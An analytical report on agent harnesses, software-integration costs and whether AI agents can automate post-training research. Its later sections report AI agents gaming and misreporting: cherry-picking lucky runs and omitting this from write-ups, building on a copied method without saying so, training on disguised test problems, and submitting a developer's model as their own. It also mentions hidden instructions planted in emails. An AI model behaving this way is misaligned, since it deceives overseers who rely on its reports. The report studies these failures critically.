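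This comparison may be unfair to the commercial products, because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR's test also used models from 2025 and covered specialisation only for programming, which general models already know well.

Engineering simulation is a better test of whether an unusual field needs its own harness. Setting up a simulation of air flowing around a car takes an expert, and researchers have built agents for this with separate planners, writers and reviewers. Shi and Zhang gave the same tasks to four general coding agents in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026). On the largest test, with 110 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code succeeded 96.4% of the time and the specialised system 88.2%. But Qwen3.5-Plus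 in another general harness succeeded only 77.2% of the time.

The specialised system's score comes from its original paper, so a better underlying model may explain part of the difference. Shi and Zhang's experiments that used only Opus 4.6 are more convincing. Telling the agent to reflect on its work before running the simulation, a common feature of specialised agents, made no difference. Any general coding harness can let an agent rerun the simulation software to correct its errors, and raising the limit from two runs to ten increased the success rate from 71.8% to 96.4%.

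Field knowledge still helped. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 80.9% of cases without tutorials for the simulation software, 92.7% when the tutorials were optional, and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one. An engineering firm may therefore get more from collecting good worked examples than from designing a team of agents. But on a different test with 15 harder cases, neither the specialised system nor any general agent solved more than five.

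Evidence from programming also suggests that better models depend less on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on one coding test depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. A minimal harness came within a point of the best. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 6,028 attempts across 45 tests by three frontier models, each run in both its maker's harness and a general one. In both kinds of harness, the main causes of failure were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke other parts of the program.

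In other comparisons, the choice of harness made a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in a harness made for coding and 34% in a general one. That general harness may have been a poor one, since METR's did fine. Stronger evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model, one of the most capable available, scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the neutral one.

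*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes two studies that help explain the disagreement. In one, five models answered questions that required research and tools. On the harder questions, the best model gained the most from the harness, although the authors had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to it. The other study compared ten models in two coding harnesses. More capable models benefited less when the task was to fix a described bug, but more when the work was open-ended. A strong model may need no help with a task it has nearly mastered and still benefit from better tools on a harder one.

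Very weak models also have trouble using a good harness. Yang and colleagues adapted harnesses to small models on seven business tasks, and the more capable of these models gained 48.8%, while the less capable gained 15.5%. For the budget requests, they gave a small Gemma model a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and a check that stopped it from sending the same message twice. Its score rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, matching Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8% of the cost. The adaptation worked best when every case followed much the same steps, as happens in a lot of office work but not in mergers.

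Cost may be the more lasting reason to design a harness carefully. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the harness altered the pass rate by at most 8 points but the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI developers have to build customer-service agents, draws a similar conclusion. Without a budget limit, a frontier model with the company's policy and tools makes a good agent, and the developer has little to do except write the prompt. On a tight budget, the developer has to divide the work between cheaper models and trim every prompt.

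### Will connecting software stay expensive?

People who expect integration to remain a large cost point out that organisations differ even within the same industry. Two manufacturers may use the same purchasing software, but one stores renewal dates in a dedicated field and the other types them into the notes. Managers may be able to approve contracts up to $50,000 at one company and up to $10,000 at the other. A general model won't have these details until someone supplies them.

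In a banking test in *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent has to serve customers according to a bank's internal rules, which it must find among roughly 700 documents. The best published results were around 25%, and placing the necessary documents in the prompt raised them to only about 40%. Finding the right information was therefore a large part of the problem, but applying unfamiliar rules through unfamiliar tools caused most of the remaining failures. Stronger models should get better at this, and there is also plenty of room for a better harness to improve the results.

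A company with specialised harnesses for contracts, invoices and hiring has to maintain all three and send each request to the right one. *Harness-Zero* (2026) notes that a single shared harness avoids this work but gives up some of the gains from specialising, and proposes training the model to do what the harnesses did. The Stanford results suggest that this can work with reinforcement learning, though the company would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models.

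The opposing view is that firms' software is already usable by people, so a general agent that can learn a new program as an employee does will need no special connection. Progress has been fast enough to take this view seriously. When the OSWorld 2.0 team and its partners tested the models, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and the later Opus 5 completed 31.4%. Models can also write connections themselves. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model designed the harnesses, and 43% of the successful designs included new tools.

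This argument is strongest for technical work, such as writing a connection, handling errors and updating it when the software changes. All of that is programming, which models do best. Other work is legal or organisational. Someone has to approve the model's provider, check that privacy law and client agreements allow the provider to see the data, decide which records the assistant may change, and take responsibility if the assistant cancels the wrong contract. Law firms must also keep some clients' files away from lawyers who act for their opponents, however good the assistant is at finding them.

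Suppose connecting the contract assistant to the purchasing database costs $20,000 in programming and $10,000 in security checks, legal advice and staff time. If AI reduces the programming cost by 90%, the total falls from $30,000 to $12,000, of which only $2,000 is for programming. Better models can prepare the paperwork for the connection, but they can't approve it.

Letting an agent operate software through the screen can make the permission problem worse. An agent that logs in as a purchasing manager can usually do everything the manager can, including approve payments. A supplier could hide instructions to the agent in a contract or email. A custom function or MCP server can limit the agent to reading the contract's value, even if it is tricked into trying to do more. Firms may therefore keep paying for narrow connections long after models can work without them, at least for systems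 that move money or hold confidential files.

Supporting the rules a whole field shares takes less work per firm than supporting each firm's own arrangements. A legal-software company can build one system for keeping clients' files apart and sell it to hundreds of law firms, but each firm still has to record which lawyers may see which files, and update the list whenever someone joins or a new client arrives.

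## Can AI systems carry out the specialising themselves?

Software connections, training data and training runs all need skilled people. Thomson's final training run accounted for only about 1% of what Thomson Reuters spent. If AI agents could do more of the work, each new specialist model would cost less and developers could try many more versions. This is the main reason to expect gains from specialisation to accelerate.

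In the earlier example, training the contract assistant cost $18,000 and saved $0.09 per contract, so it paid off after 200,000 contracts. If $15,000 of that was an engineer's time and agents cut this part to $1,500, the total would fall to $4,500 and the training would pay off after 50,000 contracts. A firm willing to spend the original $18,000 could make four attempts and keep the best.

### Which steps can agents do now?

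To train a specialist, someone has to find or write the data, build environments if the training uses reinforcement learning, run the training and test the result. Agents can already do much of the data work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes DataMaster, which searches for useful datasets and keeps a record of what it has tried, and ANDES, which generates new examples based on reports of a model's weaknesses. Agents can also build simple environments, as LegoEnv showed.

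Running the training is mostly programming. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small Gemma model to write Python functions. It found a public dataset, filtered out examples that overlapped with the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, the run hit a time limit with 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained again, then used 30,000 examples for a final version. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in just over nine hours, and Opus 4.5's own usage cost $4.62.

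Agents can also run a test and act on the score. But people still have to decide what the specialist should be good at and supply a test that measures it, as the researchers did in this example.

### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues gave agents four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven tests. For each of the 28 pairings of a model and a test, the agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and no starter code. It could choose any data and training method, but it couldn't train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another AI model checked for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

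The table compares the results with the finished versions the models' developers released. The Opus 4.6 scores date from March 2026. The others come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper that also introduces its own system of agents.

| Test | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
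| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The weight of each test is proportional to

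1 / (official score − untrained score)

With these weights, the overall average shows how much of the gap to the official versions an agent closes on a typical test. For Opus 4.6 this is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is 66%, and for TrainExplorer 72%.

Some of that improvement is easy to get. The untrained models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%, a gain two-thirds as large as the one Opus 4.6 achieved. The later results go well beyond this. The November comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

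The agents clearly beat the official versions only at calling software functions. In one March run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought a Gemma model to 89% on a test of this skill, compared with 67% for Google's version. Google also had to make its model safe and good at conversation and many languages, whereas the agent had one target. A firm that wants a specialised model also has one target, so this comparison is more relevant to specialisation than to building general models.

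In March, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, then adjusted the data and settings, and rarely tried other training methods. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks.

TrainExplorer is a harness designed to fix this. One agent chooses methods to try from a library of more than 300 papers, and the others change one part of the process at a time to see what helped. GLM-5.2, the model behind its agents, scored 31.7% in the general harness Claude Code and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. In a test on the smallest base model, removing the library lowered the average from 37.8% to 32.5%, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2%. So part of the agents' weakness came from how they organised their experiments, which a better harness can improve.

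### Can agents invent better training methods?

PostTrainBench mostly rewards agents for using known methods well. Agents that can do this would make specialised models cheaper, but they could speed up progress much more if they also discovered better methods.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI systems can specialise models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours, and no internet access, to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method was too recent to be in either model's training data.

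GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's would have scored 51.5. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain, but it made training much slower, and the small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A developer using these agents would need an expert to check every claimed improvement, which would reduce the saving.

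Epoch AI then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of any model tested, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" and built its method on a partial copy of SDPO, without mentioning this in its account. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several poor results. Their scores therefore can't show whether either model could have invented the method. Neither model matched the original paper's result, so knowing the idea wasn't enough to reproduce it.

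This is a demanding comparison, since SDPO is a published success and many human research ideas fail. It also covers only one method, but a second study found a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The two papers appear to be the rejected ones that Kapoor and colleagues describe, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate evidence.

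Agents do better when a research problem has a clear score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 models to make the training of a small language model more efficient. Fable 5's best result closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 35.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Fable 5 did worse than Sol on Epoch AI's test. Success at improving a known procedure doesn't seem to predict success at inventing a new one.

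### Why Anthropic's figures look better

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This can be true even if Claude can't complete a research project alone. A company's research includes a lot of debugging, data preparation and routine experiments. Claude could lead a quarter of that work while people choose the questions and notice when a result looks wrong. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects, in which one bad decision can ruin all the later work. An agent that can't finish such a project alone could still be very useful with a person checking each stage.

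METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

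Even 26% would have a limited effect on overall speed. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. With p at 0.26, that is 1.35 times. In reality, Claude's share takes time too, and a share of the work isn't necessarily a share of the hours. But the result fits Anthropic's August risk report, in which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. The Decoder reports that people reviewing code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

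The estimate also depends on what counts as leading. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also said that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Claude leading just 26% of the work unless the two figures measure very different things. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Ratings like these from several companies would be easier to compare than one overall percentage.

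### Learning on the job

Specialisation could also accelerate if models learned from the work they do for a firm, without anyone preparing a training set. Researchers call this continual learning, and Patel's argument about expert data depends largely on whether models will manage it.

Suppose a lawyer tells the contract assistant that one supplier counts notice periods in working days. A new employee would remember this and apply it to that supplier's other contracts, but not to other suppliers' contracts. To do the same, a model would have to learn from a single correction, judge how widely that correction applies and keep its earlier abilities. If many firms share the model's parameters, it would also have to avoid revealing one firm's corrections to another.

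The simplest approximation is to store notes. The harness saves the correction in a file, where the lawyers can check or delete it, and adds it to later prompts. But if they make 2,000 corrections a year and each note takes 50 tokens, a year's notes add 100,000 tokens to every request. The harness then has to search for the relevant notes and may miss some. TrainExplorer keeps similar notes about its experiments, recording each change, its effect on the score and the lesson for later attempts.

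Periodic retraining is the other approximation. Every few months, the department could fine-tune the assistant on its corrected work. This can teach habits that nobody has written down, but each lesson has to wait until the next round, and the assistant may forget things it learned earlier. The RSI-Dojo project uses the idea to teach a model to do post-training better. It generates practice tasks, collects records of agents' attempts and trains the model on those records.

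Models have so far shown little sign of improving through experience alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they learned from earlier games. One game isn't enough to show whether models can learn this way, and the test provides little evidence about retraining. Engram's model did improve by studying Harvey's invented law firm, but it learned from an archive of finished documents, not from its own mistakes at work.

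### Computing, grading and cheating

Experiments still cost money when AI systems do the engineer's work. At the $2.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Rank and colleagues assume, a ten-hour PostTrainBench run costs up to $30. OpenRSI, which is building larger tests of AI research agents, lists a post-training task that needs 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the same prices, one run would cost $52,000 to $63,000. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs.

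Agents can try ideas on small models first, but the results don't always hold for large ones. Khatri and colleagues found that the method that looked better early in training could level off at lower performance. Long training runs also limit how quickly agents can learn. Tenet's training took two months, so an agent that had to wait for the result of each such run could learn from only about six a year.

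Grading is an even bigger obstacle for work like legal memos. Suppose agents cheaply produce 100 versions of the contract assistant, and a lawyer reviews 50 memos from each at $300 per memo. The reviews would cost $1.5 million. A model could grade the memos for much less, but the agents would then be searching for whatever that grader rewards, including its mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that judging AI on Epoch's real tasks took more work than most standard tests do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

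Agents can overfit to a test that they can easily run many times. Opus 4.5 checked its Python specialist on 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. If an agent tries eight equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The inflation would be smaller if every version answered the same questions, because their errors would be correlated, but the agent's choice would still depend partly on luck.

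Some agents broke the rules. Rank and colleagues' audit of later runs found 23 suspected violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be better at finding such shortcuts. The evidence is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no violations. But the automatic judge may have missed some, especially subtle ones. A legal department that uses an agent to train its assistant should therefore keep the hundred test contracts on a separate system and use them to score only the final version.
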